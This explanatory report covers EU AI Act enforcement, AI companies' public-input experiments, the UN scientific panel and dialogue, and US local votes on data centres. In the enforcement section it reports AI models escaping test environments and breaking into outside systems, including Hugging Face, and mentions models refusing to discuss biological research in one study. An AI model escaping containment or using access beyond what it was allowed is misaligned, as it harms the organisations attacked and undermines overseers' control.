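Campaigners also complained about the consultants the Commission hired to help run the process. One of them, Wavestone, had a contract with Microsoft to promote the use of its AI assistant in French companies. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions (Kroet, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, 2025). The consultants prepared meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments, so they could have affected what the chairs noticed. The investigation did not identify any provision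 that changed because of the consultants' work.

### Who signed

Some 26 companies were among the first to sign, Kroet reported on 1 August 2025. The Commission's later list has 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French company Mistral AI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and has to show in other ways that it complies with the rules on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign any chapter. No Chinese developer appears on the list.

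The signatories have since set up a taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, to discuss how to apply the code. Developers therefore still have a regular forum with the regulator, even though the wider drafting process has ended.

A company that refuses to sign the code is still bound by the Act. Meta has the same legal duties as Google if it offers a comparable model in the EU, but it cannot use the code to show that it has met them. Most large developers, including some that had lobbied hard against the text, signed it, apparently for this legal convenience.

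### Enforcement in 2026

The duties applied from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now require providers to hand over documents and correct failures, and it can run its own evaluations of their models. In serious cases it can restrict a model's availability in the EU, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

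The AI Office first used these powers in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq dates them to 29 August. The Office asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. It also wrote to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

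In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reported that its model Claude had broken into three organisations' systems during security tests. A testing partner had misconfigured the environment, which gave the model real internet access, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

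Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing a Euronews report, says the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission received the replies on 24 November. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the replies. The Commission had not yet fined any developer under these rules.

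The case depends on whether the Act covers research at all. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers both incidents. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Article 55 partly supports the Commission, because it covers systemic risks from a model's development as well as its use. By signing the code, OpenAI and Anthropic also recognised that they should assess risks throughout development, including before release. If the lawyers are right, however, the Commission has very little power over a model that its developer has not released.

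The AI Office is small for the work it has to do. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). It also faces pressure from Washington. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies. Civil society groups still urged the Commission to use its new powers. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of those groups, said the first three to six months were likely to "set the tone for years" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

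### Developers abroad and open-weight models

The Act applies to any provider that offers a model in the EU, wherever it trained the model. The AI Office sent its requests to Chinese companies as well as others, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The EU's rules reach further abroad than Britain's copyright law does. Under the Act's preamble, a provider should have a policy for respecting EU copyright law even if it copied the works in another country.

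This reach depends on access to the European market. Most large developers want that access, but one that expects regulatory trouble can release a model elsewhere first. Developers can also use their most capable models internally to speed up their own research without releasing them, a use the EU's market rules were not designed for.

Developers who release open-weight models under a free licence are exempt from some of the documentation duties, unless the model carries systemic risk. All of them must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

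Enforcement is harder after a developer publishes a model. The Commission could fine the original developer, if it can collect the money, or order the developer to stop offering the model in the EU, but it could not recall the copies. Someone who modifies a copy may also become a provider, but the Commission's July 2025 guidelines generally treat them as one only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original model. Removing a model's safeguards usually takes far less computing power.

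## Public input organised by AI companies

Some AI companies ask the public for input, although no law requires them to. The company chooses the participants, writes the question, and decides afterwards what to do with the answers. The question has nearly always been how a model should behave.

### A constitution from a thousand Americans

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that experiments with public decision-making, asked about a thousand Americans to help write rules for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment in unusual detail.

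Anthropic already trained its Claude models on a "constitution", a list of principles that its employees had compiled partly from documents such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, the company acknowledged that this gave developers an outsized role in choosing a model's values. It wanted to see what would happen if people outside the company wrote the list.

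A survey firm recruited 1,002 adults to mirror the US population by age, gender, income and region, though its tools did not allow matching by race. People could join only if they had recently read news about generative AI and talked about it with friends or family. The team added these conditions because participants in an unscreened pilot had been confused and submitted nonsensical statements. About 58 per cent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT in March 2023, and presumably fewer would have met both conditions. The sample was therefore more representative of adults who already followed the subject than of adults in general.

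Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and write new ones for others to vote on. The team supplied 21 statements as examples, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants had to vote on at least 30 statements before they could add any. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. They never discussed the statements with one another, so the exercise was closer to a poll with open questions than to a citizens' assembly.

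The Collective Intelligence Project then cut the 1,127 statements to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and anything the training method could not use. The moderators removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the chatbot had no means of reporting anything. They also removed a proposal to keep AI from people with criminal records, which concerned who may use AI rather than what it should say.

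### From votes to principles

The Polis software places participants who voted alike close together on a two-dimensional map, then divides the map into clusters. It found two clusters, one nearly twice the size of the other.

The team ranked the statements by "group-aware consensus", which multiplies the share of each group that agrees:

consensus = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

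A statement supported by 90 per cent of one group and 80 per cent of the other would have scored 0.72, just below the cut-off of 0.723. One supported by 95 per cent of the larger group and 40 per cent of the smaller would have scored only 0.38, although about three-quarters of all participants agreed with it.

The team went down the ranking until it had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution, because it did not know how a much longer list would affect training. The cut-off had no basis in democratic theory.

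*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. The formula partly meets this objection, since a statement needed the agreement of at least 72 per cent of each group to pass. But it did not protect people who were outnumbered within their own group, and it favoured statements that hardly anyone opposes. A proposal to put the common good ahead of individual rights failed, as did one to put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare, so the constitution does not address a question on which a company could have used the public's guidance.

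Participants did agree about most things. On the median statement, the share who agreed and the share who disagreed were 75 percentage points apart.

Finally, the team merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". About half the concepts in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public version put more weight on objectivity and on access for disabled people, and it more often encouraged good behaviour than forbade bad behaviour.

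### How the model differed

In this kind of training, a chatbot produces two responses to a prompt and a second model picks the one that better fits a principle. The developer uses many such choices to train a third model to score responses, then trains the chatbot to produce responses that score highly. Anthropic trained two small models this way, one on the public constitution and one on its standard constitution, and kept everything else the same.

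| Test | Public constitution | Standard constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and reasoning (MMLU), correct answers | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K), correct answers | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, Elo points | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness, Elo points | 0 | 22 |

Elo ratings are calculated from the results of head-to-head comparisons. A lead of 22 points means that human raters would prefer the standard model about 53 times in 100. Huang and colleagues describe that difference as only just statistically significant, while the company's own account reported no significant difference.

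The clearest change was in social bias. One test measures how often a model relies on a stereotype when a question about people does not include enough information to answer it. The public model was less biased in all nine categories, and the difference was larger for disability than for most of the others. Anthropic called the overall difference clear but small.

The public model also more often declined to give political opinions than the standard model did, but it was more likely to answer factual questions whose answers some people dispute. When researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the standard model refused to answer, while the public model explained why scientists think it was real. Both behaviours fit a constitution that stresses objectivity.

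Some choices that nobody voted on also had large effects. Early versions of both models replied to the word "hey" by apologising for their "inappropriate and harmful" previous responses. The team fixed this by giving less weight to the training data about harmlessness. It also reused prompts from its earlier work. It later thought this was probably a mistake, because some of the public's principles may have had little to do with those prompts. No test directly measured whether either model followed its constitution.

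### What Anthropic did afterwards

The models in the experiment are now several generations old, and neither constitution is in use. However, when Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it added a principle from the public constitution that the model should be understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities. According to Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024), the new principle reduced stereotypes in the model's answers. Anthropic had published most of the model's other principles in May 2023.

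In January 2026 Anthropic replaced the list with a long document that explains the reasons for its rules. Anthropic had asked outside experts and earlier versions of Claude for feedback on the text. The announcement mentions no public vote.

Anthropic also used an AI interviewer in December 2025 to ask Claude users in 159 countries about their hopes and fears, as described in *What 81,000 people want from AI*. The participants were customers who had accepted an invitation, and the company did not ask them to decide any rules.

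Anthropic also held discussions with scholars, clergy and others from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. In one session, they discussed how a mentor can act as an outside conscience. Anthropic's researchers then gave Claude a tool it could use during a task to get a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* reports markedly less misaligned behaviour in several internal tests, although the researchers had not worked out whether the reminder or the pause to use the tool was responsible. The idea for this research came from outsiders, but they were specialists whom the company had invited. Anthropic said only that it hoped such conversations "might inform" the constitution.

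### OpenAI's grants and survey

In May 2023 OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in democratic decision-making about AI. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) limited the experiments to what rules AI systems should follow, within the law. Nearly 1,000 teams applied, according to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024).

The winners built tools such as video discussion platforms and ways for crowds to audit a model. They soon ran into difficulties, which VentureBeat summarised in an article on whether the programme was more than public relations. Opinions could change from day to day, people without good internet access were hard to reach, and polarised groups struggled to agree. If opinions are that unstable, a company's single survey is weak evidence that the public supports a rule.

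Rappler reported that 85 per cent of one team's participants supported a clause stating that the chosen policy should be expanded and updated regularly, which few people would oppose. Taking part also made people more likely to think that the public could help guide AI.

OpenAI formed a Collective Alignment team to build on the prototypes. In August 2025 it published a survey of more than 1,000 people around the world about its Model Spec, the document setting out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that respondents largely agreed with the document, and that the company changed it in response to some of the disagreements.

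The survey used invented prompts about principles people might reasonably disagree on, such as fairness and presenting a range of opinions. In later work with the same prompts, OpenAI had participants rate criteria for a good answer, with positive scores for "do this" and negative scores for "avoid this". Participants could add their own criteria, but nobody else saw or rated them. On Polis, by contrast, hundreds of strangers could support a participant's idea.

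The survey affected company policy more directly than the grants did. It was still consultation in Arnstein's sense, because OpenAI wrote the document, chose which parts to ask about and decided which objections to accept. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents such exercises as a way to "help keep humanity in control" of how people use AI and how developers shape its behaviour.

### Meta's community forums

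In October 2023, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a forum in which 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how chatbots should give advice and interact with people. Participants read briefing materials, talked in small online groups and put questions to experts. Stanford surveyed them before and after the forum.

Most participants accepted that a chatbot could draw on past conversations or behave in a human-like way, as long as users were told. A 2024 Meta forum discussed similar questions about AI agents with people from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, so the participants in Meta's exercises were less predominantly American than those in Anthropic's.

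The best-documented effects are on participants' opinions. Meta presented the forums as a source of guidance for its products, but this description is too general for outsiders to trace a particular change in a model to the forums. Anthropic's single principle about disability is easier to check.

### AI agents that speak for people

All these exercises took up people's time, and a company can hold only so many. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers from the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, tests a possible way round this limit. Each AI agent interviews a person and then argues for that person's views in a discussion with other agents. After each round, another AI system drafts a policy.

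The researchers began with simulated people, using life stories written by a language model. In all 1,000 discussions about governing large groups of AI agents, the representatives agreed at the earliest opportunity. Real people rarely do that, so the researchers switched to a task with unavoidable conflict, in which the representatives had to divide a budget among four AI safety priorities.

To measure influence, they compared the budget each simulated person wanted with the one the group adopted. The score is 100 minus half the sum of the differences. For example, if someone wanted to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent among four priorities and the group gave each 25 percent, the differences add up to 40 and the score is 80.

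Across 5,947 discussions, an agent won more for its client if it spoke later or if the client had told it to write longer messages, be less cooperative or state its preferences in numbers. Agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 won the most and those based on Mistral Large the least. A citizen with a better agent could therefore have more say than a neighbour with the same opinions. The researchers also had to discard 53 discussions because models refused to talk about biological research. The developers' safety training probably determined which subjects the public's representatives would discuss.

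Next, 746 Americans tried three procedures in random order. In the first, they joined a discussion with four AI agents playing other people. In the second, an agent interviewed them and spoke in their place. In the third, a single AI system interviewed them and wrote the budget alone. Average satisfaction on a ten-point scale was 7.6 for taking part directly, 6.9 for having an agent and 6.1 for the single system.

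Anthis and colleagues report that, on one questionnaire, agents closed 68 per cent of the satisfaction gap between the single system and direct participation. The same calculation gives about 58 per cent when based on participants' direct comparison of the procedures, and 40 per cent when based on the ratings they made during the discussions. On fairness, agents closed 82 per cent of the gap, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant. The study did not compare agents with a discussion among people. Asked to imagine such a discussion, participants split evenly over which they would prefer.

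Simulated people cannot consent to anything, which is the strongest objection to using them. A real person may later suffer from a risk they accept, and can refuse it or withdraw, whereas a character invented by a language model has nothing at stake. Whoever writes the prompts can also produce as many approving characters as they like. Researchers can still use simulations to find flaws in a procedure, as Anthis and colleagues did, but approval from simulated people cannot make a policy legitimate.

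Agents that represent real people are a harder case, since people already let lawyers and elected representatives act for them. But someone who answers a short interview has agreed only to have their views represented, not to accept whatever the agents decide. They also miss arguments that might have changed their mind. In the experiment, people's own budgets shifted by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they took part directly and 13.9 when an agent took part for them.

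Anthis and colleagues suggest that agents could discuss confidential information that companies and governments cannot share with the public. This could let outsiders' views influence decisions about unreleased models. But it would make consent harder to establish, because the people represented could not see the evidence behind the decision or check how well their agents had argued. Anthis and colleagues recommend using agents to amplify human input, not to replace it.

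### The decisions that stayed closed

None of the company exercises let participants decide whether to train a model, how fast to proceed or when to release it. A pilot that the Collective Intelligence Project ran with OpenAI in June 2023 came closest. It asked Americans to rank the risks of AI, and OpenAI's *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* says that the results would inform the company's model evaluations and release criteria. But a ranking does not define how much of any risk is too much, so OpenAI would still have set the level of risk at which it held a model back.

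Companies have an obvious reason to invite public input on how their models behave before inviting it on release decisions. Adding a principle about disability has almost no downside for a developer, whereas a six-month delay could lose it customers to rivals. Participants could also judge a chatbot's answers from everyday experience, but they would need the company's test results to judge whether a model is safe to release.

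Huang and colleagues warn that their method does not cover a company's organisational and governance decisions, and that it could do harm by distracting attention from public input into those decisions.

Wider research on participation in AI shows the same pattern. Fernando Delgado and colleagues reviewed 80 papers on participatory AI projects in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023). Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, cite the review as evidence that most projects are merely consultative. The organisers gathered information from communities, or consulted proxies instead, but made the decisions themselves.

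Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 12 industry practitioners and other specialists about public participation at AI companies for *Going Public* (2023), a study by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. The interviewees generally believed in participation, but found it expensive and worried about exploiting the people who took part. The work was scattered among teams, and companies had little incentive to be open about it. The study concluded that participants got no power over decisions and had little lasting effect on the companies. Twelve interviews are a small basis for judging an industry, and most of the exercises described above came later. OpenAI's changes to its Model Spec suggest that public input now has somewhat more effect, though OpenAI still makes the decision.

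### Participation-washing

Critics accuse an organisation of "participation-washing" when it involves people to make a decision look democratic but gives them no power over it. Mona Sloane and colleagues accused the machine learning field of this in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2022). They also pointed out that people do a great deal of work on AI systems, for instance by labelling data, without having any say in them.

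Pandey and Saxena suggest why this keeps happening even where officials mean well. They studied documents about three American public-sector systems, including Detroit's police surveillance cameras. Agencies recorded participation in forms they could process, such as attendance figures and coded comments. Demands not to use a system at all did not fit these forms and tended to drop out of the record.

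Their evidence concerns public agencies, but Anthropic's experiment had a similar filter. Every principle had to complete the phrase "Choose the response that". If a participant had written that Anthropic should stop training larger models, the moderators would presumably have removed the statement as irrelevant, however many people agreed with it. The filter made technical sense, because no chatbot can carry out such an instruction, but it also meant that nobody could learn from the results whether participants wanted the company to slow down.

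Defenders reply that limited input still improves products. One example is the disability principle, which Anthropic's employees had not thought to include. Small exercises also develop methods that a public body could later use for larger decisions. Huang and colleagues published their data and code, so anyone can rerun the ranking with a different cut-off. OpenAI's grants paid for tools that other organisations could adapt.

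Both replies fairly answer the claim that such exercises are worthless, but they do not address the charge about power, because a company can learn a lot from people it is free to ignore. Ordinary market research also improves products, but it is not considered democratic. The charge fits some exercises better than others. Huang and colleagues explicitly avoid claiming that their participants spoke for the American public, whereas OpenAI, in talking about keeping humanity in control, promises more than a survey can deliver.

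A company could respond to this criticism by binding itself in advance, for example by promising to adopt any principle that passes a published threshold, or to give public reasons for each one it rejects. Even a binding promise about a constitution would apply only to the company that made it. Other proposals avoid relying on a company's promise. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026), for example, proposes a citizens' council to select model constitutions for federal contractors.

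## The United Nations dialogue and scientific panel on AI

Most people live in countries that neither train frontier models nor belong to the European Union, and no AI company has to ask for their views. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) cites United Nations (UN) figures showing that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the main discussions of AI governance. The UN created the panel in 2025, along with the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting open to every government, but neither body can make rules.

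### From the Global Digital Compact to resolution 79/325

The idea for the Panel came from an advisory body to the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, according to Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington. On 22 September 2024 the member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, a statement of shared aims for digital technology. They agreed in the Compact to set up the Panel and the Dialogue but left the details for later.

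Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations that followed, during which the limits on military subjects became tighter. In the opening lines of an early draft of the UN General Assembly's *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), the words "non-military domain" described only the Compact. By 17 July 2025, negotiators had extended the limit to everything the two bodies do, and it stayed in the final text.

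The Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025 without a vote. The UN reported that Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, told the Assembly that the group had been flexible but had not given up its main demands. One of these was capacity-building, or helping countries acquire the skills, computing power and institutions to use and govern AI.

The military exclusion removes a large part of the subject, since armies and civilian businesses can use the same frontier model. Because of the exclusion, the Panel left autonomous weapons and the military aspects of chemical and biological risks out of its first report.

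### Forty experts

The final resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), set out how to choose the Panel. The Secretary-General had to hold an open call with published criteria and recommend 40 people for the Assembly to appoint for three years. No more than two could share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff could not serve. Candidates had to disclose conflicts of interest. The UN (2026) says it considered more than 2,600 people. Members serve in a personal capacity. The Panel's leaders are Yoshua Bengio, who had also helped to draft the EU's code of practice, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

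The United States had let the resolution pass without a vote, but it demanded one on appointing the members on 12 February 2026. The Assembly approved the appointments 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour alongside China and Russia, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). Ukraine abstained because it doubted the Russian nominee's independence.

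The American representative called both bodies a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", as recorded in the UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. She told the UN not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. Neither body has that power, but she objected to the UN having any role at all. Despite the US objection, two American scientists serve on the Panel, along with two Chinese scientists.

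China voted for the appointments and asked the Panel to treat capacity-building as a core issue. At the Dialogue in July, its ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, called for the UN to remain the "main channel" for AI governance. He also defended each country's right to choose AI products without having to take sides, according to *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026) by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. China gives up little by supporting the two bodies, because neither can restrict a Chinese developer and both give a lot of attention to capacity-building, which it wants to promote.

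The Panel reviews existing research and publishes one report a year, with shorter briefs when it sees a need. The resolution requires the report to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so members can describe a danger but can't tell governments which law to pass. The EU's AI Office can now test models and demand company documents, but the Panel has no right to do either.

### The first report

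The members wrote their preliminary report in three months, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). Much of the report concerns who holds power over AI. Private companies produced 91 per cent of notable models in 2025. The United States had 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15 per cent. A few firms therefore make many of the decisions about safeguards and release, and government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share.

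The Panel also found that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. It warned, much as Collingridge had, that evidence may arrive too late for policymakers to use. Its members had little evidence about which existing rules work, and they plan a separate brief on that question.

Specialists already knew these findings, but the Panel added agreement among experts from the United States, China, Russia and many smaller countries. This was only a "broad consensus", because no member had to endorse every point. Governments that distrust each other's research may find such a document easier to use.

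METR's November estimate was that time horizons double about every 3.6 months, so an annual report will struggle to keep up.

### Who speaks at the Dialogue

Under the resolution, the Dialogue meets for up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York, and is open to governments and "all relevant stakeholders". Admission did not guarantee much speaking time. On the first morning in Geneva, the programme gave governments a two-hour plenary session and everyone else one hour, according to eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Governments and other participants had to sign up in advance for the thematic sessions, according to a UN transcript. Organisations outside government could apply to co-chair these sessions alongside ministers.

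Two ambassadors, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, chose the main topics and wrote the closing summary. Participants did not negotiate or vote on the summary, so no government had to accept anything in it. In Arnstein's terms, the first Dialogue was a consultation, even for states.

### The consultation and the Geneva meeting

Consultations began in January 2026 and drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). The respondents were self-selected, but the disagreement matters because governments will have the final say on any text the UN negotiates.

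The Dialogue met on 6 and 7 July. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, the co-chairs' summary lists more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organisations. Other attendance totals range from 2,200 to 4,200, perhaps partly because several related events took place in Geneva that week.

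*Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), by three legal scholars, compares the governments' statements. The EU, Australia and Uruguay called for AI grounded in human rights law. The Group of 77 and China did not mention human rights, nor did Japan or Türkiye in their own statements. The scholars also found few suggestions about where governments could act to stop AI development from threatening peace or security. They thought access to AI, together with the ability to govern it, was the most promising subject for commitments.

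The co-chairs reported four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces:

- AI holds great promise for development, provided that countries weigh the risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions persist, and closing them requires investment and cooperation.
- Human rights, and especially the protection of children, must receive attention throughout the life of an AI system.
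- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a distinctive place to meet.

The third point is generous, since many governments had left human rights out of their statements, though the omission doesn't mean they opposed human rights. The first two points are closest to what governments had asked for. They would spread the ability to use and build AI, which may be fair to poorer countries but would not slow frontier research.

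### What happened to the Citizens' Track

Davies, in *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, argued for a "Citizens' Track" that would have given ordinary people a regular place in the process. He works for Connected by Data, a British campaign group, and wrote on behalf of several groups that promote public participation.

He asked the co-chairs to invite citizens' assemblies around the world to discuss the Dialogue's questions and report back in 2027. He also wanted people who had taken part in earlier public exercises to have speaking slots, and he wanted the Panel to examine gaps in the evidence about public attitudes. In the longer term, a transnational assembly would contribute to the agenda. As a model, he pointed to an assembly of 100 people convened for the COP30 climate conference, whose members spent more than 40 hours learning about the subject.

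The UN had published the Dialogue's draft agenda and structure before Davies wrote, so he limited his suggestions for July to ones that would fit them. The format of the first meeting was therefore largely settled while the co-chairs were still asking how people should contribute to it.

The campaign launched the track on 7 July at a roundtable in the Geneva Graduate Institute, according to Connected by Data (2026), while the official meeting continued at the Palexpo conference centre. The next day it joined a programme of side events at the UN's Geneva headquarters, which 180 people attended, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026).

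The co-chairs saw participants converging in four areas, none of which mentions the proposal for citizens' assemblies. The closest is the fourth, which calls for "multistakeholder engagement", but in UN practice that usually means engaging organisations rather than people chosen by lot.

The Citizens' Track on AI campaign did better outside the official process. It lists about 30 supporters, published its recommendations on 31 July for the next Dialogue, and scheduled workshops in September to design a toolkit for local assemblies. But even if the UN adopted the track in full, citizens would only be advising a forum that has an advisory role. Unlike the proposals for a global assembly on how fast companies develop AI, the campaign's submission also did not ask for a say over that question.

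In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five coalitions of civil society groups urged the co-chairs to make a "precautionary approach" the baseline for developing AI as well as using it. They also wanted the summary to call for bans or moratoria on systems that pose unacceptable risks to human rights, and to give examples, including mass biometric surveillance and AI that meaningfully increases the threat from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

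In their third point, the co-chairs ask people to consider human rights but do not ask anyone to stop anything. The coalitions also complained that they had few chances to engage directly with governments, and asked for help with visas and at least two weeks' notice of panel changes.

Some wording from outside government appears to have reached the summary, or at least matches it. Davies had argued that capacity-building should mean more than access to technology, and the Panel had devoted part of its report to the same point. Developing countries were also asking for capacity, so the submissions may have made little difference.

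### The AI summits

A separate series of AI summits began at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023 and continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The host country decides whom to invite. Britain invited fewer than 30 governments, including China's, along with companies, researchers and a few campaign groups. Members of the public took part only through an outside People's Panel, which followed the event for four days, questioned experts who had attended and wrote recommendations. France invited a wider range of participants in February 2025, but the United States and Britain refused to sign the closing declaration. India's summit in February 2026 was even larger. Civil society groups still felt they needed a joint initiative to increase their influence there, according to MAP-AI's *Oral Input into the Informal Stakeholder Consultation* (2026).

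The summits have a mixed record on promises. Governments at Bletchley commissioned a regular scientific report, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) is the latest edition, with contributions from more than 100 experts. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit, with thresholds beyond which they would not develop or deploy a model unless they could reduce the risks. The leading American developers published frameworks in time, although xAI's was a draft. Mistral AI missed the deadline. The UN's Panel observes that developers still define such thresholds themselves, without standard tests or outside verification. Still, the summits, which are smaller than the UN Dialogue, obtained a promise from companies about their own research, which the Dialogue has not attempted.

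### What a forum without powers can achieve

Supporters of the Dialogue see it as the first stage of a longer process. Before it met, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposed a step-by-step roadmap. The history of climate negotiations offers some support for this approach. The UN's climate panel published its first assessment in 1990, so governments had a shared account of the science to start from when they negotiated the climate convention agreed in 1992.

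Governments approve the summaries of the climate panel's reports line by line, so they find it harder to disown the findings later. The AI Panel published on its own authority, which helped it finish in three months but left every government free to ignore the result. The climate convention set no binding limits on emissions. A 1997 protocol set them for only some countries and took effect in 2005.

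Frontier AI allows much less time, because models can improve a great deal even in the ten months between the first and second Dialogues.

Critics fear that meetings like these will take the place of binding rules. The same week, the UN also launched the AI for Good Global Commission in Geneva, which is supposed to widen access and build trust, not regulate. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the commission has more than 40 members, including heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese company ZTE, but nobody from civil society or academia. Sonia Livingstone, a British member of the scientific Panel, signed an open letter objecting to the commission's membership. A government or company could easily present a seat on such a commission as evidence that it takes AI governance seriously, which makes the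 critics' concern easier to understand.

Still, there is little sign that the Dialogue has displaced other efforts. The UN was not already negotiating binding limits on civilian frontier AI, and the EU began enforcing its own rules less than a month after the Geneva meeting. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, said that agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible", and abolishing a two-day meeting would not make it easier. The more serious difficulty is that the United States, which has most of the world's AI computing power, rejects the UN's role. Better evidence is unlikely to change that, because the American objection is to the UN's authority. Some proposals therefore rely on the United States and China dealing with each other directly.

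The next Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with co-chairs from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, according to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The resolution gives them a more demanding task than their predecessors had, which is to hold talks among governments to reach "common understandings" on priorities for international AI governance. Other participants can contribute but not negotiate.

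Any understandings will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. The Assembly may then decide whether the two bodies continue. It could ask the Panel to seek safety data from developers, and the Panel's members have said they are ready to take on new tasks. But Assembly resolutions do not bind companies, so a developer could refuse unless its government required it to share the data.

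## American votes on data centres

AI companies need data centres, which are buildings full of chips, to train and run large models. Data centres use a great deal of electricity, and many use water for cooling. In the United States, a company usually needs permission from a city or county to build one, and it often wants a tax break as well. Residents elect the officials who decide and, in many places, can overrule them in a binding vote. Cambridge had the same kind of power over a site when it regulated recombinant DNA laboratories in 1977. A company that loses a binding vote in an American town cannot build there, whereas companies can ignore a UN forum and British ministers could consult on AI training without changing the law.

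Data centres also run email, video streaming and office software, so people can oppose one without having an opinion about AI. But companies have proposed them at a much faster rate since ChatGPT appeared, and the new ones are far larger. Builders measure a data centre's size by the electrical power it can draw, in megawatts (millions of watts) or gigawatts (thousands of megawatts).

### How residents can stop a building

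Zoning rules determine what owners may build on their land, and a large data centre often needs a change to them, which the council can refuse. The council in Elk River, Minnesota, refused when a company wanted to build in a light industrial zone next to a brewery, as CBS News' *Elk River City Council rejects ordinance amendment* reports.

A council can also declare a moratorium, usually for six months or a year, while it writes new rules. Eagan, another Minnesota city, passed one for a year, and a data centre company sued. *‘I wouldn't call it panic’* (Long and Webb, 2026) describes the industry's alarm when New York announced a one-year statewide moratorium in July 2026. By November there were more than 500 moratoria across the country, according to a Tom's Hardware report cited in The Vanguard USA's *Trump Says U.S. Firms Can't Build Data Centers Overseas* (2026).

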